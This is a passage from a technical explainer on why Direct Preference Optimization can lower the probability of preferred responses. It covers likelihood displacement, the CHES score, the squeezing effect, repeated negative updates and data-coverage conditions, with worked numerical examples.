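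This also suggests why probability can shift to an answer with the opposite meaning. Similar tokens have similar unembeddings, and subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share. The difference can be nearly perpendicular to the chosen token's unembedding, $u_w$, and Razin and colleagues often found a relatively large perpendicular component in the models they tested. Since unembeddings tend to encode meaning as directions, a shift along that component may be largely unrelated to what made the chosen token the better answer.

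If the hidden state stays fixed and training updates only the unembeddings, the expression reduces to $k(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)|h|^2$, and the chosen token cannot lose probability. Displacement on a single pair of tokens therefore requires the hidden state to change.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembeddings $(-1,0)$ for "No", $(-1,1)$ for "Never" and $(1,-2)$ for "Yes". Training changes only the hidden state, which starts at $(-1,0)$. This gives "No" and "Never" a score of 1 each and "Yes" a score of −1.

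The preferred response is "No" and the rejected one is "Never", so training moves the hidden state along the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never", which is $(0,-1)$. The score of "No" doesn't change, because its unembedding is perpendicular to this direction. For each unit of movement, the score of "Never" falls by 1 and that of "Yes" rises by 2. The table covers the move from $(-1,0)$ to $(-1,-2)$, with the loss computed for $\beta = 0.1$.

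| Distance moved | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | Ratio of "No" to "Never" | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.693 |
| 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.6 | 0.671 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 2.7 | 0.644 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 7.4 | 0.598 |

The loss falls throughout, and the model ends up answering "Yes" 87% of the time. "No" gains a little at first, because "Yes" is still too rare to absorb much of what "Never" loses. Once "Yes" holds about 16% of the probability, the sum in the theorem is large enough to make the rate negative, and "No" starts to lose probability. The theorem gives the rate only at a single moment, so it has to be applied at each point along the path.

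Suppose instead that "No" is the preferred response and "Yes" the rejected one. The hidden state moves along $(-2,2)$, and a quarter of that step brings the loss to the same 0.598. "No" again loses probability, from 0.47 to 0.37, while "Never" rises to 0.62 and "Yes" drops below 0.01. This displacement is far milder because the probability moves to another refusal.

Keeping the unembeddings fixed matters here. If they were trained too, the $|h|^2$ term in $S$ would add an upward push on "No". At the end of the path in the table, that push would be 4.5, against a net downward push of 1.7 from everything else, so the probability of "No" would be rising again. But if all the unembeddings were ten times longer and the hidden state ten times shorter, every probability would be the same and the downward push would be much stronger than the upward one. Whether "No" falls therefore depends on the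 relative size of hidden states and unembeddings as well as the similarity between the two tokens.

### From tokens to whole responses

Razin and colleagues extend the theorem to responses of many tokens, which have a hidden state before each token, for pairs whose first tokens differ. The unembedding terms remain for the first token, and the extended theorem adds inner products between hidden states. Each product is multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's next-token predictions at the two positions. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in three models and two datasets. When the coefficients are positive and the hidden states point in similar directions, as they usually do, products between the chosen and rejected responses lower the chosen response's probability, and products within the chosen response raise it.

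Setting every coefficient to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - |H_w|^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states along the chosen and the rejected response. The score has the same form as the condition for a falling chosen response, $g_w\cdot g_l - |g_w|^2 > 0$, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training.

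To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles: the lowest, the 25th, the 50th, the 75th and the highest. They trained a model with DPO on each subset separately, in three runs, and recorded how the average log-probability of that subset's preferred responses changed. They repeated the procedure with two other measures of similarity. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. The other was the inner product of the two responses' last hidden states.

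The CHES ranking of the five subsets exactly matched their order by severity of displacement, and this held across the models. Five subsets would match by chance once in 120 tries. Preferred responses lost the most log-probability in the highest-scoring subset and gained in the low-scoring ones. Neither edit distance nor the last hidden state predicted displacement. When Razin and colleagues chose the subsets by either measure, the preferred responses gained log-probability in almost all of them, and the few falls were minor. They report similar findings on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with the IPO loss.

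The score depends heavily on length, so it is less certain what exactly it measures. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different UltraFeedback responses were positive. If every inner product had the same value $a$, the score would be $a\,n_w(n_l - n_w)$, where $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses. A chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200 would score $10{,}000a$, and the reverse would score $-20{,}000a$, regardless of how similar the texts were. Razin and colleagues noticed in their data that rejected responses tended to be longer in high-scoring pairs, and chosen responses in low-scoring ones. They used a length-normalised version to filter data for a later experiment. The comparison by percentile had no baseline that used length alone, so it does not show how much of the prediction came from similarity.

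The extended theorem is also less informative about which responses gain probability, because the coefficients for a third response can have either sign. Razin and colleagues leave open which kinds of response gain probability when the answers are long.

### The forward-KL argument

A rival explanation requires no hidden states. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that the fall is to be expected, given how developers choose the reference policy. They start from an identity:

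$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The average change in log-probability of responses sampled from the reference policy is the negative of the forward KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained policy. This divergence is zero before training and positive once the policy has changed, so the log-probability of those responses must fall on average, whichever training method is used.

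The identity applies to the chosen responses only if they resemble samples from the reference policy. Developers often finetune the reference policy on the chosen responses alone, as the original DPO paper recommends when no suitable model exists. If the finetuning succeeds, samples from the reference policy are distributed like the chosen responses, and the average chosen response has to lose probability.

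We can also see this without the identity. Supervised finetuning on the chosen responses aims to maximise their average log-probability. If it reached the maximum, any later change to the model could only lower that average or leave it the same.

Rafailov and colleagues tested the prediction with Pythia 2.8B on a dataset of Reddit summaries. When they finetuned the model before DPO, the log-ratios of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell while the margin grew. When they skipped finetuning, the average log-ratio showed little trend, and the log-ratio of the chosen responses stayed above zero. This is good evidence that finetuning before DPO matters, at least for one small model and one task.

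However, the identity constrains only the average log-ratio over reference samples. In the earlier example, the reference policy gave the chosen response a probability of 0.30, the rejected one 0.20 and all others combined 0.50. The average is −0.36 for the policy that drifted, which lowered the chosen response to 0.20, and −0.34 for the policy that behaved as intended, which raised it to 0.70. Because the average is nearly the same in both cases, its unavoidable fall is not evidence that drift is unavoidable.

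Song and colleagues object to the premise itself. It is more natural, they point out, for developers to sample both responses from the reference policy and then have someone judge which is better. Then the chosen and rejected responses taken together resemble reference samples, but the chosen ones are the better half. The identity now fixes only the average over both halves. If $M$ is the average margin and $K$ the forward KL divergence, the average log-ratios are

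$$\text{chosen: } \tfrac{M}{2} - K, \qquad \text{rejected: } -\tfrac{M}{2} - K.$$

With a margin of 10 and a divergence of 3, chosen responses gain 2 on average and rejected ones lose 8. With the same margin and a divergence of 7, chosen responses lose 2 and rejected ones lose 12. Under this more realistic premise, rejected responses must fall, but chosen ones fall only if the divergence is large relative to the margin. Even this weaker premise often fails, because the dataset was collected beforehand from other models.

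Song and colleagues offer another explanation, in which a fall in the probability of both responses can be a good sign. Their example has three responses with feature vectors $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. A response's score is the inner product of its features with trainable weights, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. Suppose the data contain only the first two responses and prefer the second. Training then shifts weight from the first feature to the second. The first response's score falls, the third's rises by the same amount, and the second's doesn't change. By the time the second response is 7.4 times as likely as the first, the three probabilities are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87.

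These are the probabilities that "Never", "No" and "Yes" reached in the earlier example. If the third response is the best of the three, DPO has moved probability to a response better than any in its data, and both responses in the pair had to lose probability for that to happen. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but they differ in whether continuing in the direction from the rejected to the chosen response leads to better or worse responses. A single pair provides no information about that.

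### Other proposed causes

Earlier papers had suggested several further causes. In the single-token experiment, preferred tokens lost probability during DPO on one prompt and one pair, which helps distinguish between those causes.

**Small edit distance.** Arka Pal and colleagues showed in controlled settings that displacement can occur when the two responses differ by only a few edits. "No" and "Never" differ by one substitution, as do "Yes" and "No", but in OLMo-1B only training on "No" over "Never" raised the probability of the opposite answer. Edit distance also failed to predict displacement in the test on UltraFeedback. A small edit distance probably matters only when the responses also have similar hidden states.

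Displacement does not require limited model capacity or many training examples, although Tajwar and colleagues partly attributed it to both. The preferred token also lost probability in a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a single preference pair.

Training on more examples can lower a preferred response's probability, even when the preference pairs don't contradict each other. Razin and colleagues prove this for single-token responses. Suppose "No" is the preferred answer to one prompt, and the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.20 and "Maybe" 0.05 on that prompt. Training on a second prompt, where "Sure" is preferred to "Maybe", also makes "Sure" more likely on the first prompt, which lowers the probability of "No". This happens when the two prompts' hidden states have a positive inner product, as they did for every pair of prompts checked in the Persona data.

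**The finetuning stage.** Preferred tokens also lost probability in models that skipped the initial finetuning, so the drop doesn't require this stage either. This evidence is limited, because some of those drops may only have reversed gains from earlier in the same run. The Pythia comparison suggests that finetuning contributes to the lasting decline over a full run. The coupling condition may explain why. Finetuning on the chosen responses makes them more likely, which tends to shorten $g_w$, and the coupling can more easily outweigh a shorter $g_w$.

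Ren and Sutherland suggest that displacement results from the squeezing effect, which they derived for a model with a fixed hidden state. Razin and colleagues reply that in this setting the upward push on the chosen token always outweighs the squeezing, so the effect cannot fully explain displacement.

In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) compare how sensitive the loss is to the probability of the chosen response, $\pi_w$, and that of the rejected response, $\pi_l$. The derivative with respect to $\pi_w$ divided by the derivative with respect to $\pi_l$ is $-\pi_l/\pi_w$. If $\pi_w$ is 0.30 and $\pi_l$ is 0.03, the loss is ten times as sensitive to $\pi_l$. They argue that DPO therefore concentrates on rejected responses and ends up overestimating responses outside the data.

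The imbalance depends on the choice of units, because the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size. Ma and colleagues also assume that the responses' scores are almost uncoupled, so that a step on one pair raises the chosen response's score by $a$, lowers the rejected one's by $a$ and leaves all other scores unchanged. The chosen response's log-probability then changes by $a(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)$. This is the same expression as with a fixed hidden state, apart from the constant in front. It is never negative, so without coupling a step on a single pair cannot cause displacement.

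It can still cause drift. Under the same assumption, the log-probability of every response outside the pair changes by $a(\pi_l - \pi_w)$. When the rejected response is more likely than the chosen one, it loses more probability than the chosen one gains, so every response outside the pair becomes more likely.

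## Why is it risky to keep pushing down responses the model rarely gives?

A softmax cannot lower one response's probability without changing the others. If training pushes down a response that was already rare, it can take almost no probability from that response. Most of the probability that moves comes from responses nobody rejected, and it goes to the response that was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

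### One step against one response

Their proof concerns a simple classifier, in which trainable weights turn a fixed vector of features into scores and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. One gradient step that lowers $\log p_j$ changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_j = -\eta(1-p_j), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\,p_i \quad (i \neq j),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector. The rejected response's score falls, and every other score rises in proportion to that response's own probability. This follows from the formula $\log p_j = z_j - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Raising the sum lowers $\log p_j$ just as lowering $z_j$ does, and the likeliest response contributes most to the sum.

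Suppose four responses, A, B, C and D, have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01, and $\eta = 1$. Rejecting D lowers its score by 0.99 and raises the other three scores by 0.60, 0.25 and 0.14. The new probabilities are about 0.69, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.002. B and C lose probability even though their scores rise, because A's score rises more. D loses less than 0.01 while A gains 0.09, so more than nine tenths of A's gain comes from B and C.

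Rejecting A with the same step size gives probabilities of about 0.45, 0.36, 0.18 and 0.01. A had a large probability to begin with, and the other three all gained.

For small steps, a short calculation shows which responses gain. The log-probability of a response $i$ other than the rejected one changes by about

$$\eta\,(p_i + p_j - S), \qquad S = \sum_k p_k^2.$$

In the example, $S$ is 0.44. When D is the rejected response, another response gains only if its probability is above 0.43, and only A meets that condition. When A is the rejected response, its own probability of 0.60 exceeds $S$, so all the others gain. $S$ is close to 1 when the model is confident and close to 0 when its probabilities are nearly equal, so squeezing is worst when training pushes down a response that a confident model rarely gives.

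Ren and Sutherland prove that a step of any size lowers the probability of the rejected response and raises that of the most likely other response. They describe the other effects as trends and illustrate them in a simulation with 50 classes. Pushing down the most likely class moved its probability to the next few most likely classes. Pushing down a class with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 lowered the probability of every class except the most likely one, including several that had been fairly likely before the step.

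### The same step, repeated

A fixed dataset can contain the same rejected response many times. The table repeats the step from the example and lists the probabilities of A, B, C and D in that order.

| Steps taken | Rejecting D every time | Rejecting A every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.14, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.14, 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.69, 0.20, 0.10, 0.002 | 0.45, 0.36, 0.18, 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.03, 0.0001 | 0.10, 0.68, 0.21, 0.009 |
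| 5 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.007, 0.000002 | 0.004, 0.90, 0.09, 0.003 |

Five rejections of D leave A with 98% of the probability. Rejecting A raises both B and C for the first two steps. By the third step, A has become unlikely, C starts to lose probability, and B eventually reaches 90%. Squeezing can therefore occur even when the rejected response starts out common, because training can make it rare and then keep rejecting it.

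The effects of rejecting different rare responses also add up, because each rejection raises the probability of the same favourite response. Ren's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, discusses accumulated gradients under the heading "Positive Gradients Scatter, Negative Unite". It attributes this squeezing of probability into the favourite to "improperly applied gradient ascent", which places the fault in which responses are pushed down rather than in pushing down at all.

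### What the push on the chosen response changes

The proof covers a negative gradient alone, but DPO also pushes the chosen response up. If the two responses are single tokens that follow the same text, the terms $\eta\,p_i$ from the two pushes cancel. The chosen token's score rises by $\eta$, the rejected one's falls by $\eta$, and the other scores don't change. Preferring C to D in the example gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.49, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.003, so A loses probability and there is no squeezing. Razin and colleagues objected that squeezing cannot fully explain displacement in this setting, and Ren and Sutherland accept the point.

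Full-length responses are different because the chosen and rejected texts share a context only up to the first token where they diverge. After that, the model predicts each rejected token from a context that doesn't occur in the chosen response, so only the downward push acts there directly. The upward push still affects those positions through the shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate when the two texts are dissimilar, but they leave how the two pushes interact to future work. Squeezing is therefore a plausible mechanism for DPO on real responses, but it needs experimental evidence.

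### Where the probability went in language models

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked probe texts: ChatGPT rephrasings of both responses, answers to other prompts, and strings of random words. Under DPO, all of them ended up with lower log-probability. The chosen response fell more slowly than its rephrasings, and the rejected response fell faster than its rephrasings, as one would expect if training that pushes a response up or down also pushes similar texts the same way, but more weakly.

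One way to look for the missing probability is to add up the log-probabilities of the model's top token at every position in a chosen response. In one experiment, this sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. For a 100-token response, that would raise the typical top token's probability from 0.32 to 0.53.

This is good evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated, even at positions inside the chosen responses, where the downward push acts mostly indirectly. But the sum is computed along the text of the chosen response, so the top tokens may not form anything the model would write by itself. Eight epochs is also a long run for DPO.

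They ran two further tests of the explanation. One varied the supervised finetuning before DPO between zero, one and ten epochs. Log-probabilities fell faster during DPO after longer finetuning. They attribute this to the model making more confident predictions and giving rejected responses lower probability. The result doesn't distinguish squeezing from coupling, though, because longer finetuning also makes the chosen responses' gradients smaller, which leaves those responses more exposed to coupling.

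The other test changed how rare the rejected responses were at the start of DPO. The baseline finetuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on chosen responses only, while the alternative finetuned it on both chosen and rejected responses. Both then went through the same DPO stage. With the alternative, the top-token sum dropped when DPO began and finished well below the baseline's, and the other probes fell more slowly. We would expect the early drop if the rejected responses had become the model's most likely outputs and DPO was now pushing down the peak of the distribution. The slower fall of the other probes is weaker evidence, because making rejected responses more likely also makes their gradients smaller.

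Answer quality also improved, at least in this one small model. Before DPO, the alternative won only about 47% of comparisons with the baseline, which is unsurprising after finetuning on rejected answers. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. The comparisons left out degenerate answers, such as endless repetitions of a phrase. Ren and Sutherland found that both models produced some of these, but the alternative produced fewer.

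### Why fixed data make squeezing worse

Rejected responses written by other models often contain tokens that the trained model would rarely choose. In the UltraFeedback comparison described earlier, models tended to assign higher probability to their own responses than to those in the dataset. Offline training with such data therefore starts in the unfavourable case, pushing down D rather than A. Initial-policy data start out better, but the dataset stays the same while the model changes. A response that was likely when the model wrote it can become very unlikely after enough updates, and it still stays in the dataset.

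DPO does weaken both pushes as the margin $m_\theta$ grows, because it scales them by the factor $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$, but this factor falls slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is 0.50 at the start, 0.27 at a margin of 10 nats and 0.12 at 20 nats. At 20 nats, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of nearly 500 million. A larger $\beta$ weakens the pushes at smaller margins. The factor reaches 0.12 when $\beta m_\theta = 2$, so at $\beta = 0.5$ it does so at only 4 nats.

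The factor that slows the updates also depends on the margin, not on how rare the rejected response is. The margin measures change since the start of training, so every pair starts with a factor of 0.50, even if the reference policy would almost never produce the rejected response. When the chosen response also becomes less likely, the margin grows more slowly than the rejected response's log-probability falls. In Mouiche and Bahi's run with Pythia-410M, the margin grew by little more than half as much as the rejected responses' log-probability fell, which at $\beta = 0.1$ would still leave a factor of about 0.19. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in models that process images and text, and adds a weight that shrinks as the rejected response itself becomes unlikely.

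### Does the gradient explode?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, make a stronger claim: the push against a rejected response grows without limit as that response becomes rare. They differentiate the DPO loss for one pair with respect to the two probabilities. In the notation used here, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)}{\pi_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_l} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)}{\pi_l}.$$

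If $\beta$ is below 1 and the rejected response's probability $\pi_l$ goes to zero, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to $\pi_l$ goes to infinity, while the derivative with respect to the chosen response's probability goes to zero. "3D-Properties" concludes that the probability of rejected responses drops drastically, that DPO degrades into suppressing them and loses control over the chosen ones, and that probability disperses over responses outside the data.

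The derivatives are correct, but the explosion, like Ma and colleagues' imbalance, depends on differentiating with respect to probabilities. Training adjusts parameters, and a rare response's probability hardly changes when they do. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta \pi_l = \pi_l \nabla_\theta \log \pi_l$, and the factor $\pi_l$ cancels the $1/\pi_l$ that caused the explosion. This leaves a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$ on each of the two log-probabilities, equal in size however rare the rejected response is.

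For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, both responses start with probability 0.3, and training lowers the rejected one to 0.0003 while the chosen one stays at 0.3. The derivative with respect to $\pi_l$ grows about 670-fold, from 0.17 to 111, while the weight on the rejected response's log-probability falls by a third, from 0.050 to 0.033.

Yan and colleagues contrast DPO with reward models, for which they find that the loss derivatives for the two responses are equal and opposite. This contrast also depends on the units, because they differentiate the reward model's loss with respect to rewards and the DPO loss with respect to probabilities. A DPO policy's implied reward is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant that cancels within each pair, and the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to that reward are equal and opposite too.

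Yan and colleagues' toy experiment still shows drift. A small network chose among ten responses to four prompts, and two responses appeared in no preference pair. Over 500 epochs of DPO, the preferred responses first gained and later lost probability, while the two unseen ones gained it. Two unseen responses are too few to distinguish scattering from squeezing. They acknowledge that the toy exaggerates the effect, since practical DPO usually runs for one epoch and uses each pair only a few times. They suggest treating each toy response as a single token, because tokens recur many times in a real dataset.

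### A theory of repeated negative updates

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* that when training keeps pushing down the same recorded action as the policy changes, the action becomes less likely with every step, but the gradient of its log-probability never shrinks. The negative updates therefore don't weaken as the action becomes rare. When training pushes an action up, the gradient does shrink as the action becomes likely, so the updates weaken.

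For a softmax, the squared length of this gradient with respect to the scores is at most $2(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the action's probability. The push therefore levels off below a fixed limit, and under constant pressure the probability falls exponentially. In the four-response example, the first rejection of D divides its probability by 4.2 and the fifth by 6.8, and the factor approaches 7.4 as A gains nearly all the probability. The gradient can be unbounded for the Gaussian policies common in robot control, but not for the scores of a language model.

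The bound also suggests a sounder reason why the rejected response can dominate a DPO update. The gradient for a token with a probability of 0.9 has a length of at most 0.14, compared with at least 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01. Even with equal weights on the two log-probabilities, a rare rejected token can move the scores at least seven times as far as a likely chosen token, and displacement requires the rejected response to have the longer gradient.

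Huo and colleagues then ask whether training on a mixture of positive and negative examples ever settles down. The answer depends on $\rho$, the total weight of the negative examples divided by that of the positive ones. If $\rho$ is below 1, the policy can come to rest at

$$m_+ + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(m_+ - m_-),$$

where, for a softmax policy, $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the weighted average distributions of the positive and the negative examples. Training on the positive examples alone would end at $m_+$, and the negative ones push the policy beyond it. Suppose $m_+$ is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and $m_-$ is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). With $\rho = 1/4$ the policy settles at about (0.63, 0.30, 0.07). With $\rho = 1/3$ the third probability reaches zero, which a softmax can approach but never attain, so from that point on there is nowhere to settle even though positive examples still outweigh negative ones three to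 one.

DPO weights the chosen and rejected responses equally, which corresponds to $\rho = 1$. In this case, the theory predicts that the policy's scores will drift endlessly unless the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution. This drift could in principle move probability to good responses. The theory assumes fixed weights and unlimited reuse of unchanging data, whereas DPO's weights shrink as the margin grows.

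Huo and colleagues also analyze a weight that shrinks as the rejected action's probability falls, and their result gives a rough idea of how much DPO's own weight slows that fall. At large margins, DPO's weight $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$ is roughly proportional to $\pi_l^{\beta}$ if the chosen response's probability holds steady. With a weight of that form, the probability of a repeatedly rejected action falls like $t^{-1/\beta}$ after $t$ steps. This is slower than exponential, but with $\beta = 0.1$ each doubling of the number of steps still divides the probability by about 1,000.

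Researchers trained the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on a frozen set of correct and incorrect solutions to Countdown puzzles, which ask for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. They compared DPO with their own method, which reduces the push against incorrect solutions once these become unlikely. The DPO model solved 8.5% of held-out puzzles within eight attempts, while the model trained with their method solved 15.7%. Only 66% of the DPO model's answers were valid expressions, compared with 99% for the other model. DPO started from a finetuned model that could already do the task, and the model's performance fell during training.

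One would expect more malformed answers if probability had moved outside the pairs. However, these results are scores, not log-probabilities, and the two methods differed in their loss and starting model as well as in how they treated rare failures.

### Negative updates can also help

A downward push can still help training. In a simulated decision problem, Huo and colleagues varied the strength of the negative examples and found that a moderate amount raised the reward on held-out cases above what positive examples alone achieved, while larger amounts lowered it again. They had built the problem so that the best action lay beyond the positive examples, in the direction of the push, so the result doesn't show how often the push helps.

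In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) separated the DPO update into its upward push on chosen responses and its downward push on rejected ones, and studied both over whole training runs. They took the fully trained model's answers to held-out prompts and, at earlier checkpoints, computed whether each push moved the model towards those answers. Their measure is an inner product of gradients, which they checked closely tracked the actual effect of a single step.

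Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback. On held-out prompts from the same dataset, the upward push on chosen responses moved the model towards its final answers, while the downward push on rejected ones had no clear effect of that kind. On prompts from a different dataset, the upward push moved the model towards its final answers early in training and the downward push moved it away, but later the two switched roles. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar reversal. Removing the downward push early in training lowered win rates, as did removing the upward push late. Wang and colleagues conclude that the downward push acts as a regulariser early on, and suggest that its later influence on unfamiliar prompts may help DPO generalise better than supervised finetuning.

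They also warn against extending the one-step squeezing result to a whole DPO run. In unlearning, where training only suppresses responses, they found that the downward push steadily steered the model towards particular answers. In DPO, which also promotes chosen responses, the steering depends on the phase of training and on the prompts.

The late phase is harder to interpret than the early one. The final answers are whatever the trained model says, good or bad. If rejected responses determine what a model says on unfamiliar prompts late in training, that could be useful generalisation or drift. The removal tests took away the negative half only early in training, so they don't show which it is. In Wang and colleagues' comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, a schedule that shifts weight from the chosen to the rejected responses during training beat ordinary DPO. This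 is evidence against the idea that late negative updates are always harmful, although the schedule also weakens the negative half early in training, when their removal test suggested it was useful.

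## What does a fixed dataset leave undecided?

Many different policies can have the same DPO loss, so the loss can't be used to choose among them. The number of such policies depends on the data's coverage, which is how much probability the data distribution assigns to the responses a trained policy might produce.

The RLHF objective restrains the policy on every response because its reverse KL penalty averages over the policy's own samples. Suppose the reference policy gives a strange response a probability of $e^{-100}$, and training raises it to 10%. That response then makes up about a tenth of the samples and adds almost 10 nats to the divergence. In DPO, a response that is in no pair adds nothing to the loss, however likely it becomes. The parameter $\beta$ doesn't prevent this, because in the DPO loss it only scales the margin between the two responses in a pair.

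### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues make this precise with two conditions. Global coverage requires a single constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} \le C$$

for every policy $\pi$, every prompt and every response, where $\mu$ is the distribution that the dataset's responses come from. They take $\mu$ to be the reference policy, as in the recipe where developers sample both responses from it.

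This is a very strong condition. A policy can put all its probability on one response, so $C$ must be at least one divided by the reference policy's probability for the rarest response. If the reference policy gives a 100-token response a probability of $e^{-100}$, then $C$ is at least $e^{100}$, or about $2.7\times10^{43}$.

Local coverage is a weaker condition. It requires the ratio to stay below a constant only for policies whose reverse KL divergence from the reference policy is within a fixed radius. The local constant cannot exceed the global one, but it can still be large, because the divergence is an average and a rare response can become many times more likely without raising it much. A policy about 20 nats from the reference can give a response probability one half when the reference gave it only 1 in $10^{18}$.

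### The three-response counterexample

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail completely without global coverage, even if it learns the rewards of the covered responses almost perfectly. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy produces A and B with probability one half each and never produces C. A's true reward is 0.1 higher than B's, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

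A policy's log-ratios imply a reward for each response. Suppose the implied rewards for A and B are both too low by 0.05. Rewards are divided by $\beta$ before exponentiation, so with $\beta = 0.1$ this small error multiplies each probability by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. A and B therefore lose 39% of their combined probability, which goes to C, the only other response.

| Policy | A | B | C | Margin of A over B | Reverse KL divergence |
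|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Both rewards 0.05 too low | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 1.0 | infinite |

The divergence is infinite because the policy often gives a response that the reference policy never gives. The RLHF objective subtracts $\beta$ times this divergence, so the policy's value is minus infinity, although its mean squared reward error over samples from the reference policy is only 0.0025.

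The optimal policy and the drifted one have the same margin, so they have the same DPO loss on this pair. Song and colleagues assume in their proof that DPO recovers the rewards themselves to within a small error, but comparisons can't establish this because an error common to A and B cancels. C could therefore have any probability below 1 under DPO's actual loss.

A smaller $\beta$ makes the problem worse because it weakens the penalty in the objective, so the same reward error moves more probability. With the same error of 0.05, C receives about 10% of the probability when $\beta$ is 0.5 and more than 99% when $\beta$ is 0.01.

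IPO has the same problem. Song and colleagues show that a policy can minimise the IPO loss exactly, with unlimited data from the reference policy, and still have an infinite reverse KL divergence. IPO's target for the margin fixes the ratio of A's probability to B's but doesn't constrain C's.

### What the positive results guarantee

Global coverage is also sufficient. If it holds with constant $C$, and DPO's implied rewards have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ over samples from the reference policy, the trained policy falls short of the best achievable value by at most a multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This guarantee has little practical use for a language model, because with $C$ at $3\times10^{43}$ the bound rules nothing out unless the reward error is too small to measure.

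For reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's output always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. Developers often clip or normalise rewards, so this is a reasonable assumption. The policy that exactly optimises such a reward then satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The optimal policy's log-ratio for a response is $r/\beta - \log Z$. The first term is at most $R'/\beta$, and $\log Z$ is at least $-R'/\beta$, so the log-ratio is at most $2R'/\beta$. This bound holds for every response, so it also holds for the average.

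With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the bound is 20 nats, and a policy can come fairly close to it. Suppose the reward model assigns the maximum reward to a response that the reference policy produces about 4 times in 100 million, and the minimum to everything else. The optimal policy then gives that response about 95% of its probability. Its divergence is 16 nats, the largest that any bounded reward can produce with these settings.

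If that maximum reward is a mistake by the reward model, the result is severe drift, which the bound permits. The bound does prevent responses that start with far lower probabilities from becoming likely. With these settings, no response can become more than $e^{20}$ (about 500 million) times as likely, so one that starts at $e^{-100}$ stays below $e^{-80}$. The DPO loss sets no such limit.

Song and colleagues also show that local coverage within this radius is enough for reinforcement learning to get close to the best policy. The guarantee has the same form as the one for DPO, but with the smaller constant. Even a constant of 500 million would require an implausibly accurate reward model, so the theorem shows that the methods differ but not by how much in practice. Both results also apply to the exact optimum, which a real training run doesn't reach.

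The difference depends heavily on the reward being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning would fail on the same example if a reward model could give C an unlimited reward. DPO has no separate reward model to clip. A policy that raised a response from $e^{-100}$ to 39% would imply a reward about 10 higher than A's, whereas rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2.

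Clipping the reward model also reconciles the result with the equivalence theorem of Swamy and colleagues, which needs no coverage. The theorem requires that the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions, and clipping breaks that condition. Without clipping, both methods can be equally wrong about responses outside the data. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, instead adds to DPO a reverse KL penalty computed on fresh samples.

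### Responses the reference policy never gives

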